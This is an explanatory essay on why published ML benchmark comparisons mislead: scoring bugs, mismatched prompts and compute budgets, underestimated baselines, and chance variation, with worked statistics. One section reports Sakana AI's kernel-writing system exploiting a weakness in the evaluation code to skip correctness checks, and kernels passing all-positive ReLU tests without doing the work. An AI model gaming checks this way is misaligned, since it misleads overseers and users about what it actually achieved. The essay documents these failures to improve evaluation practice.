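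The Swiss team notes that mixed training might still improve a model that has already had proper supervised fine-tuning, a combination that none of the papers tested. *MOER* (October 2026) introduces another mixed method and finds that its predecessors' formulas for learning from expert solutions all work like softened versions of supervised fine-tuning. The re-test overturns the published comparisons for the methods it covers, and the Swiss team lists seven more methods whose baselines may need the same check.

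### Speedups that came from the scoring

A one-sided error can also raise the new system's score. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that run operations on a GPU. Its kernels were compared with those of PyTorch, a standard neural network library, on KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole networks. A speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's, and a new kernel counts only if its output matches PyTorch's.

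*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations. Outsiders soon examined the kernels, and four days after the report, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described the claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" and reported that some of the kernels were bogus.

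Sakana AI admitted the fault in a statement that the technology site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a weakness in the evaluation code that in a number of cases "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness", and it could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its results.

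Even a rare scoring fault can badly distort the results of this kind of test. The system generates many kernels for each task and gives the language models the fastest ones that pass the check as examples for the next round. A kernel that skips the work and still passes will be faster than one that does the work, so the search favours it. PyTorch's kernels stay the same throughout, so the fault doesn't improve their measured speed.

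*AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) describes a simple example from a different kernel-writing system. ReLU, a common neural network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. Two KernelBench tasks tested ReLU-type operations only on positive numbers, for which the correct output is the same as the input. Kernels that returned their input unchanged passed the check, with an apparent speedup of 61,000 times. Chen's software caught both because it flags any speedup above tenfold for human review.

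Sakana AI's own follow-up gives an idea of how much such faults can inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. Its average speedup over PyTorch was 3.13 times, well ahead of the published results for Kevin-32B, another team's kernel-writing model. When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times.

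The figures 3.13 and 1.49 both come from the later run, which used newer language models, although Chen treats them as the original claim before and after correction. They therefore can't be used to correct the February results exactly. The February median was probably less inflated than the 3.13 average, since a few very large values can double an average while barely moving a median. Leaving out whole tasks also discards any real speedups on them.

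Some of the gain was real. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that checks each kernel under several conditions, and their best kernels still ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. For some simple operations, performance got worse on input sizes the search had not used. Sakana AI has replaced the original announcement on its project page with the abstract of this revised paper.

The original kernels remain in a public archive of about 30,000, and other researchers have since used them as a baseline. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how its researchers filtered them. For each of 59 tasks, they reviewed the code of the fastest kernel marked as correct. If it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Without this filter, the fault that had inflated a new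 system's score would have inflated the baseline's, and a better system might have appeared to lose.

### When a tie counted as correct

A scoring fault had inflated the results of a much simpler method two years earlier. *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, could sort texts by topic better than BERT, a well-known neural language model. It claimed that gzip won on all five datasets that differed from BERT's training data, four of them in languages with few digital resources.

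The gzip method relies on how gzip shortens repeated strings. Two texts that share many words take up less space when compressed together than separately, so the saving measures their similarity. To label a new text, the method finds the two most similar training texts and uses their label. When their labels differed, the scoring code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. The gzip method therefore got two guesses on those texts, while BERT got one.

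Suppose both neighbours have the right label for 60 of 100 texts, exactly one does for 20, and neither does for the other 20. The flattering rule counts a text as correct if either neighbour has the right label, so it gives 80%. Picking one of the two labels at random would give 70% on average, because half of the 20 ties would be correct. Opitz (2023) recalculated the scores this way in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* and compared them with the BERT scores from the original paper.

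| News dataset | gzip, original rule | gzip, random tie-breaking | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| Kirundi | 90.5% | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Swahili | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All three wins became losses. The fourth language dataset, in Filipino, was unusable for the comparison because its training and test data appeared to be identical. Opitz did not test the fifth dataset.

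Part of the claim held up. With only five training examples per topic, a version that avoided these ties by using only the single nearest text beat BERT on Kinyarwanda and Swahili, though not on Kirundi. But a basic word-counting classifier did better than both on all three languages.

### Checking one implementation against another

All of these faults produced plausible scores, and rerunning the same code would have given about the same scores again. Another person can expose such faults by writing a second implementation from the description of the method. If one implementation scores 48.3 and the other 53.8, at least one has a fault or the description leaves something out.

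When two programs produce different scores, the higher one isn't necessarily correct. In the mixed-policy case, the evidence for the higher score came from repairing the code. The Swiss team identified two specific errors, and correcting them brought the lower score to within 0.2 points of the other program's. Supervised fine-tuning takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning, so the original papers could have included this check with a modest amount of extra compute.

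The two programs also must not share the faulty component. The same DeepSpeed bug affected three training programs, TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, so if all three had produced the same low baseline, their agreement would not have been evidence that the baseline was correct.

Reimplementing a method can also expose a hidden decision. Ken Schutte, who raised the problem with gzip's ties, published his own implementation, which also lists how many texts each dataset's training and test portions share. Sinai (2023) wrote another and explains in *gzip knn* that the fault was hard to see because the original program mixed the code that predicts labels with the code that scores them. Anyone who writes the prediction step separately has to break ties without knowing the correct label.

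A second implementation will not catch every error. Two programs that use the same flawed test will give matching results, as they would on KernelBench's all-positive inputs. Ordinary variation between runs can also hide small bugs. The averaging bug lowered the score by less than a point, which a single run of each program might not reveal.

Logs can expose faults that are not visible in final scores. In four days of experiments, Chen found three faults that had each spoiled a night's results. One disabled a certain kind of hint in a comparison of runs with and without it, so for a day both sides ran without the hint. Another was a default limit that cut off the language model's replies, which made the model look worse at programming than it was. The limit was not visible in the scores, but in the log, 97.3% of 148 replies were exactly 4,096 tokens long.

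## Unequal prompts, tools, attempts and computing budgets

The 4,096-token limit in Chen's log was an accident. But anyone who tests a language model has to choose some limit on the length of its replies, along with many other settings, and two careful teams can choose differently without either making a mistake. If the new system runs with the more favourable settings, part of its lead is an artefact even though all the code works. These settings commonly affect the score:

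- **Prompt template:** the wording around the question, including the markers that tell a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins.
- **Worked examples:** solved problems in the prompt, which show the model how to reason and how to lay out its answer. Testing with them is called few-shot, and without them zero-shot.
- **Temperature:** the amount of randomness in the choice of each token. In greedy decoding there is none, and the model always picks the likeliest token.
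- **Output limit:** a model that runs out of room before it reaches an answer scores zero on that question.
- **Answer extraction:** the code that finds the final answer in a long reply. It can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.
- **Tools:** a Python interpreter, for example, does arithmetic that the model might get wrong.
- **Agent software:** the scaffold, including its rules for when the model may try again.
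- **Attempts and voting:** the number of answers the model may give to each question, and the rule for turning them into one score.
- **Computing budget:** the total computation allowed per question, including the length of the model's reasoning.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that agent software has a huge effect on the results of agent tests, especially with weaker models. It also reports that the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models, is bugs and instabilities at the companies that host models for others to use.

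The prompt template alone can greatly affect a model's score. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with and without each model's official chat template. They used greedy decoding and also averaged results over 16 answers sampled at a moderate temperature.

| Model | No template, greedy | No template, sampled | Template, greedy | Template, sampled |
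|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 68.5% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 73.7% |

The first model is a base model, trained to continue text but not to hold a dialogue. Using the chat template lowers its score by about 20 points. The Instruct models have been trained for dialogue, and their scores hardly change.

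### Voting over many answers

Attempts and voting can lift a score even further. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions of three kinds:

- On 40 questions, it gives the right answer 60% of the time.
- On 30 questions, it is right only 30% of the time, but its mistakes vary, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time.
- On 30 questions, it is right 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time.

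Suppose a model takes a 100-question test, and its chance of being right on each attempt is 60% for the first 40 questions, 30% for the next 30 and 20% for the last 30. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 39% (40 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.2 = 39 correct answers). If it answers each question several hundred times and submits its most common answer, the score rises to about 70%, because the right answer almost always wins the vote on the first 70 questions and loses on the last 30. If a question counts as solved when any attempt is right, the score is close to 100%.

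Researchers call the score from a single attempt pass@1. With k attempts, avg@k is the average of the single-attempt scores, maj@k is the score by majority vote, and pass@k is the share of questions with at least one right answer. In the example, avg@k stays at 39% however large k is, because averaging only makes the measurement steadier. A company that reported maj@k for its own model and pass@1 for an exact copy would show a 31-point lead.

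Voting is a legitimate way to use a model, and a customer willing to pay for several hundred answers per question would get the 70% score. The comparison is misleading only if the other model isn't also tested by voting over the same number of answers.

### Starting models that scored too low

A paper that proposes a new way to train a model further usually compares the result with the same model before that training. In 2025 several papers reported that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at mathematics with very little information about which answers were right. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

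In the blog post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, a standardised evaluation that also measured the effects of temperature and hardware. They did not run any models themselves. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the paper's starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 as 49.4% and the comparison score as 64.3%.

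The gains look much smaller when measured from the higher starting score of 64.3%. Random rewards took the model from 49.4% to 70.8%, which is only 6.5 points above that higher score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the original starting scores were low because of poor prompt formats, faulty answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and a lack of worked examples. If so, training might mainly have taught the model to cope with the test's format, which a better prompt could have achieved without training.

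A commenter on the post objected that the 6.5-point figure takes its two scores from two different setups. A better evaluation harness might add 15 points to every model, trained or not. The trained model would then score about 86%, and the gain would still be 21 points. Someone would have to run both models in the same harness to find out. The post's authors agreed that this would be better but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained checkpoints. They also pointed to two other papers that had measured 63.6% and 64.8% for the same starting model. The commenter concluded that the seven papers had not given enough evidence for their claims, which is narrower than the post's title suggests and doesn't mean the claims are false.

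That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with the starting model's few-shot score is not fully fair. But they argue that a method that improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

Later evidence mostly favours the critics. In Wu and colleagues' table, removing the template adds over 20 points to the base model's score and almost nothing to the Instruct version's, which suggests that removing it helps mainly models that have not yet adapted to the format. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards, they found that the apparent gains largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to what the untrained model scores with greedy decoding and no template.

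*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. The team maintains that its training results hold across several prompts. Its page links to released models, so outsiders can now try the comparison the commenter asked for.

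A low starting score is a less serious problem for this paper than for papers that present a similar gain as progress in reasoning. Shao and colleagues present their result as a warning, and write in the abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". It is still unclear why random rewards have any effect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations, including memorised test questions, and leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, training details and models.

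### Re-tests with matched budgets

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that Chandak and colleagues could not, using models whose developers had released checkpoints. They tested every model with the same family of prompts and the same answer checker, and averaged its scores over 32 attempts at each question. The four models below all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which scored 31.2% in this setup on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems.

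| Trained model | Reported score | Score in re-test | Lead over starting model in re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | −0.2 points |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | +0.3 points |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | +7.4 points |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning v1 | 48.1% | 45.6% | +14.5 points |

According to Tu and colleagues, seeds and sampling settings alone can move scores on a test this small by 3 to 5 points. The first two models' leads are well within that range, while the other two models' leads exceed it. Averages over six mathematics benchmarks show the same pattern: 49.5% for the starting model, 49.0% for Open-RS3, 50.7% for STILL-3, 55.6% for DeepScaleR and 60.2% for the Nemotron model. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce real gains, but readers could not tell from some of the headline scores which models had them.

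Budgets explain only some of the differences between the reported and re-tested scores. Tu and colleagues warn that the original teams also used different prompts, scoring rules and versions of the test files, and treat the differences as evidence of how sensitive the scores are. In 6 of the 14 comparisons they list, the score went up on re-testing.

The length of a model's reasoning is part of its computing budget too. Qwen3-4B can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode that produces longer reasoning. In Tu and colleagues' tests, thinking mode raised its AIME 2024 score from 21.9% to 72.4% and lengthened its median reply from about 8,900 to 14,800 tokens. If a company ran its own model in such a mode and a rival's model without it, that difference alone could produce a 50-point lead.

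### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sometimes an outside test roughly confirms a score but shows that it came from a different part of the system than the one its developers credited. In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. Its brain-inspired design pairs a slow planning module with a fast working module. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of much larger language models. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

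ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden puzzles and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32%, nine points lower than on the public puzzles. ARC Prize considers this drop to be at the high end of normal variation, since the two sets are not matched in difficulty. A model that had merely overfitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less.

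They then replaced HRM's two modules with a transformer, the standard language-model design, of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two-module design may not account for all of that gap, because HRM uses more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further studies that found the two modules were not the main cause of HRM's performance.

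Much of HRM's score came from the procedure around its modules. HRM feeds its draft answer back into itself to refine it. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. HRM also trains on altered copies of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colours. It then takes a majority vote over its answers to the copies, though this mattered less than the extra training data.

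HRM also uses the example pairs in each puzzle differently from a general language model, which typically sees them only in its prompt. HRM trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the answers it has to produce, and it cannot attempt a puzzle that was not in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it on those pairs alone, it still reached 31%. Training on the examples is not cheating, and 32% is impressive for such a small model. But because HRM and large language models use the examples differently, comparing their scores gives only weak evidence for the two-module design.

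### Two scores for o3

Outsiders usually cannot add or remove parts of a commercial model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could answer 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and found that it answered about 10%.

Dataconomy reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already attributed the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matches Epoch's. In a statement reprinted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), Epoch said the gap might exist because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more computing per question, or a different set of questions (180 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with Epoch's 290).

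The model had also changed. ARC Prize had tested an early version of o3, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the organisation as saying that the public o3 "is a different model" and that every released version uses less computing than the early one. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for speed and real-world use.

OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3-mini, a smaller model, showed a similar gap. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported over 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11% with its own scaffold. Elliot Glazer of Epoch wrote that the institute did not know what the higher scores in the two announcements meant. They could reflect some combination of extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting.

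Both o3 scores could therefore be accurate. Because the model, scaffold, computing budget and questions may all have differed, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each contributed to the 15-point gap. Outsiders could not test the 25% claim either. The 10% figure was the better guide for anyone planning to use the public model. Another possible problem is that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and had access to the solutions for all but 50, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses.

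### Identical setups and fair setups

In its own evaluations, Epoch AI runs every model with the same documented settings. This prevents a company from giving its own model extra help and lets others repeat the test.

But identical settings can favour one model, as they can with optimizers. Wu and colleagues report scores under greedy decoding for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The chat model leads by 21.6 points (72.2% to 50.6%) when both models get their chat templates, but by only 0.6 points (72.8% to 72.2%) when neither does.

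The same prompt can help one model and harm another. When Shao and colleagues made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The alternative is to run each system in its own best setup. This is closer to how people use models, since few would keep a prompt that lowers the score by 20 points. But the result then depends on how hard the testers looked for good settings, and a company knows its own model better than its rival's. The two setups may also use very different amounts of computing, and a 3-point lead is less impressive if it takes a hundred times as much.

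*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that when a company wants its model tested with its own tools or harness, an outside auditor should run both that setup and a standard one, and report both scores. If model A leads in both, the choice of setup probably doesn't explain its lead. If it leads only with its company's own tools, the tools may explain the lead, although the standard setup may also have suited A badly.

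### A common tuning budget in RelArena

The same dilemma arises over tuning when testers train the systems themselves. A recent example is from relational learning, which uses databases of linked tables to predict, for example, whether a customer will stop buying. In August 2026 the company Prior Labs released RelArena, a common framework for testing such methods. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) used it to re-run several methods on 21 standard tasks.

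The ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess. Each task counts as a match between every pair of methods, and a 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of winning. A method that always predicts the same value has 1,000 points.

| Method | Elo from the developers' own results | Elo in RelArena |
|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1949 | 1503 |
| RelGT | 1806 | 1605 |
| GraphSAGE | 1691 | 1714 |

The ranking in RelArena is the exact reverse of the one based on the developers' own figures. By those figures, RelGNN would beat GraphSAGE, an older and simpler method, on about 82% of tasks, but in RelArena it would win on about 23%.

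The RelGNN and RelGT papers compared their own methods, tuned for each task, with published GraphSAGE results from untuned runs. This was unfair to GraphSAGE, but it does not explain much of the reversal. GraphSAGE gained only 23 points when Hayler and colleagues tuned it, and most of the change comes from RelGNN's loss of nearly 450 points.

Hayler and colleagues attribute that loss largely to their own tuning budget, which allowed RelGNN ten combinations of settings per task. Its released checkpoints differ in nine settings, which allow more than 25,000 combinations, and its developers have not explained how they chose among them. Even with ten trials, the chosen settings beat the default on 15 of the 21 tasks, so a longer search might well have recovered some of the lost points.

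Other causes are possible. RelGNN's developers did not release their training code, so Hayler and colleagues wrote their own, which may differ from the original. RelGT also lost about 200 points, although Hayler and colleagues followed its published tuning procedure closely, and they have no clear explanation. Their results come from a single seed, and they acknowledge a conflict of interest, since Prior Labs' own TabPFN-Rel ranks first among the methods with standard tuning.

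An equal tuning budget is also hard to define, because an equal number of trials favours slow methods and equal time favours fast ones. Hayler and colleagues chose the number of trials to roughly balance the amount of computing, giving GraphSAGE four trials and RelGNN ten. The average time per task still differed widely, at 47 minutes for GraphSAGE, 73 minutes for RelGNN and more than eight hours for RelGT.

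RelArena partly addresses this problem by accepting two kinds of entry. A "model" goes through the standard tuning procedure, so that differences in score reflect the method more than the search for settings. A "system" may use its own tuning procedure, within a limit of 24 hours per task. In the combined ranking, a system called RT-PluRel is first, ahead of TabPFN-Rel. RelGNN's developers could enter it as a system to show how it performs with the tuning they consider appropriate.

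For a fair comparison, both kinds of entry must receive the same information. In the benchmark's Formula 1 database, the standard rules hide everything after a fixed date, but some published methods also used results from the years between that date and the event they were predicting. When the same model had to follow the standard rules, its score on the two yes-or-no tasks fell by more than ten points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100, and more tuning could not make up for the missing years of race results.

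## Gaps no larger than chance variation

Even when testers give two systems the same prompts, tools and budgets, a second test will usually give somewhat different scores. Chance affects a comparison in four ways:

- **Questions:** a test contains one set of questions out of many that would have done equally well, and this set may happen to suit one of the models.
- **Sampling:** a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next.
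- **Training seed:** training the same system again from a different seed gives a somewhat different model.
- **Hardware and software:** computers round numbers, and different GPUs or batch sizes lead to different rounding errors.

The "±" after a published score often covers only one of these, and papers don't always make clear which.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score an unlimited test would give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it with every score. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, with one attempt at each, the formula is:

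standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

AIME 2024 has 30 questions. A model that scores 30% on it has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 14% to 46%.

Testers often run a small test many times and average the scores. With K runs, the formula becomes:

standard error = √((Q + S / K) / n)

Q, the variance between questions, measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another. S, the variance within questions, measures how much the outcome changes when the model tries the same question again, and it is the only one of the two that shrinks with more runs.

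Suppose the model solves 15 of the 30 questions on 60% of attempts and never solves the other 15. Its average is still 30%, Q is 0.09 and S is 0.12. The standard error is 8.4 points for one run, 5.8 for ten runs and 5.5 for a thousand. More runs can't reduce it below 5.5, because the test still has only 30 questions.

A small spread between repeated runs can therefore give false confidence. In this example, averaging 32 answers per question would cut the spread between repeated tests to about 1.1 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar standard deviations, 0.7 to 1.2 points, on 30-question AIME tests, and treats gaps of a point or less as noise. This threshold is sensible for those 30 questions, but scores could shift by much more on another set of 30.

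Question noise matters for most benchmarks because they are meant to measure a general ability. It does not matter to someone who cares only about the particular questions in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of an important open problem, where a single success is impressive enough.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

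### How many questions a comparison needs

Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring a winner when two models are equally good, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The number of questions required is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. If the models answer separate sets of questions and each scores about 50%, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Detecting a 2-point gap then takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 9,800 questions per model, and few benchmarks have that many.

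Comparing the models' results on each question reduces the number of questions needed. Both models tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and these shared results cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Only questions that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. Wang found that on many benchmarks this comparison roughly halves V, to p × (1 − p), so about 4,900 questions would be enough.

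Comparing two models' answers question by question can reduce the standard error enough to change the conclusion. Suppose model A scores 74.0% and model B scores 71.0% on the same 1,000 questions. Readers who know only the two scores would calculate a standard error of 2.0 points for the gap and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so the lead is within the range of chance. If the company releases every answer, and only A is right on 110 questions and only B on 80, the standard error drops to 1.4 points and the interval becomes 0.3 to 5.7 points, which excludes zero.

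Repeated runs help more when the comparison is paired, meaning that both models are compared question by question on the same set, because much of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the models' answers. Wang gives figures for two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the models answer separate question sets, with one answer per problem, a gap must reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

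### Why temperature 0 does not remove chance

A model's score can change with the hardware and batch size used to run it, even under greedy decoding (temperature 0), which in theory produces the same answer every time. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these, the scores of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024 and 1 point on the 500 questions of MATH-500.

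Rounding can make the same model give different answers in different runs. Models commonly calculate in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. The order depends on the hardware and the batch size. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the most likely next word was "know" in one run, at 49.75%, but "have" in another, by a hundredth of a percentage point. Once two answers differ by a word, the rest of the reasoning can diverge. With 32-bit numbers, the variation on the AIME 2024 math test disappeared.

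A repeatable score still depends on which questions were asked. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs can't average out. For example, a model that gets a true-or-false question right 51% of the time will always get it right at temperature 0, while one that gets it right 49% of the time will always get it wrong.

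AI agents' scores also vary between runs, even on larger tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and temperature 0 did not reduce the variation. They warn that a gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be noise, and new records on this benchmark typically beat the old ones by less than that.

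### Training the same system twice

All these tests use a finished model. To find out whether a training method is better, researchers also need to know how much its results vary when they repeat the training.

Results sometimes vary enormously between training runs of the same method. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports four runs of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a number puzzle. Two runs ended at 7.7% accuracy and two at 43 to 47%. A team that trained only once could have reported either result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

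The sample-size formula works for seeds as well as questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies it to training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. It takes 16 seeds per method to confirm a 5-point gain, 44 to confirm a 3-point gain, and about 99 to confirm a 2-point gain.

Few teams could do 99 training runs, but some methods vary much less between runs and need fewer of them. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Its new method beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six pairs of runs, three at each of two model sizes. When training is this stable, a few seeds are enough to detect a 2-point gain, but researchers have to measure the variation to know how stable it is.

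### *A Sober Look* at reasoning models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the reported progress in mathematical reasoning exceeded chance variation. They ran nine models 20 times each with different sampling seeds. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 questions. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviations in its main results are mostly between 3 and 7 points, so the 5 to 15 points probably describe the difference between low and high runs.

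In one test, the same models ran on five computer clusters, and their AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points between clusters, even though each score was an average over several seeds. Hardware probably explains only part of this difference. If each average covered ten runs, random sampling alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of the five clusters.

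For the main comparison, the researchers tested about 30 models on six mathematics benchmarks, using one software stack and one type of GPU. They ran each model with its own best sampling settings and a suitable prompt template, and averaged the results over ten runs on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. The models below all have 1.5 billion parameters. R1-Distill is the starting model, and the others were trained from it with reinforcement learning.

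| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The ± is the standard deviation of single runs, not the standard error of the average, so two ranges can overlap even when the gap between the averages is larger than chance would likely produce. On AIME 2024, the ranges for R1-Distill and DeepScaleR overlap, but each average comes from ten runs, so the standard error of the gap is √(4.8² + 6.6²) / √10, or 2.6 points. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is more than three times that. Open-RS1's lead of 0.2 points is negligible by comparison.

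Hochlehnert and colleagues also plot recent gains against the range of results from single runs of R1-Distill, and note that the gains all fall inside it. This is a good reason not to trust a claim based on one run, but averages over ten runs may still separate the models.

They conclude that DeepScaleR was the only reinforcement-learning method applied to this model that gave robust gains across benchmarks. Tu and colleagues' re-test supports this, with DeepScaleR leading by 7.4 points on AIME 2024. STILL-3's 6-point lead here is 2.6 times the sampling error, but it led by only 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and by 0.3 points in Tu and colleagues' run of the 2024 test. When testers compare ten models, one or two may look good by luck.

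Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models without this earlier training. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, a gain far larger than chance would explain, but Qwen's own Instruct version still scored higher, at 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, beat the Instruct version of that model on five of the six benchmarks.

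The largest gains came from supervised fine-tuning. OpenThinker raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 77.1% to 88.3% on MATH-500. R1-Distill had already been trained this way, which may be why reinforcement learning added so little to it.

### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

Some gains that were real on one set of questions did not appear on another. This table shows each model's lead, in points, over the model it started from.

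| Model | Training | Lead on AIME 2024 | Lead on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | +18.2 | +18.7 |

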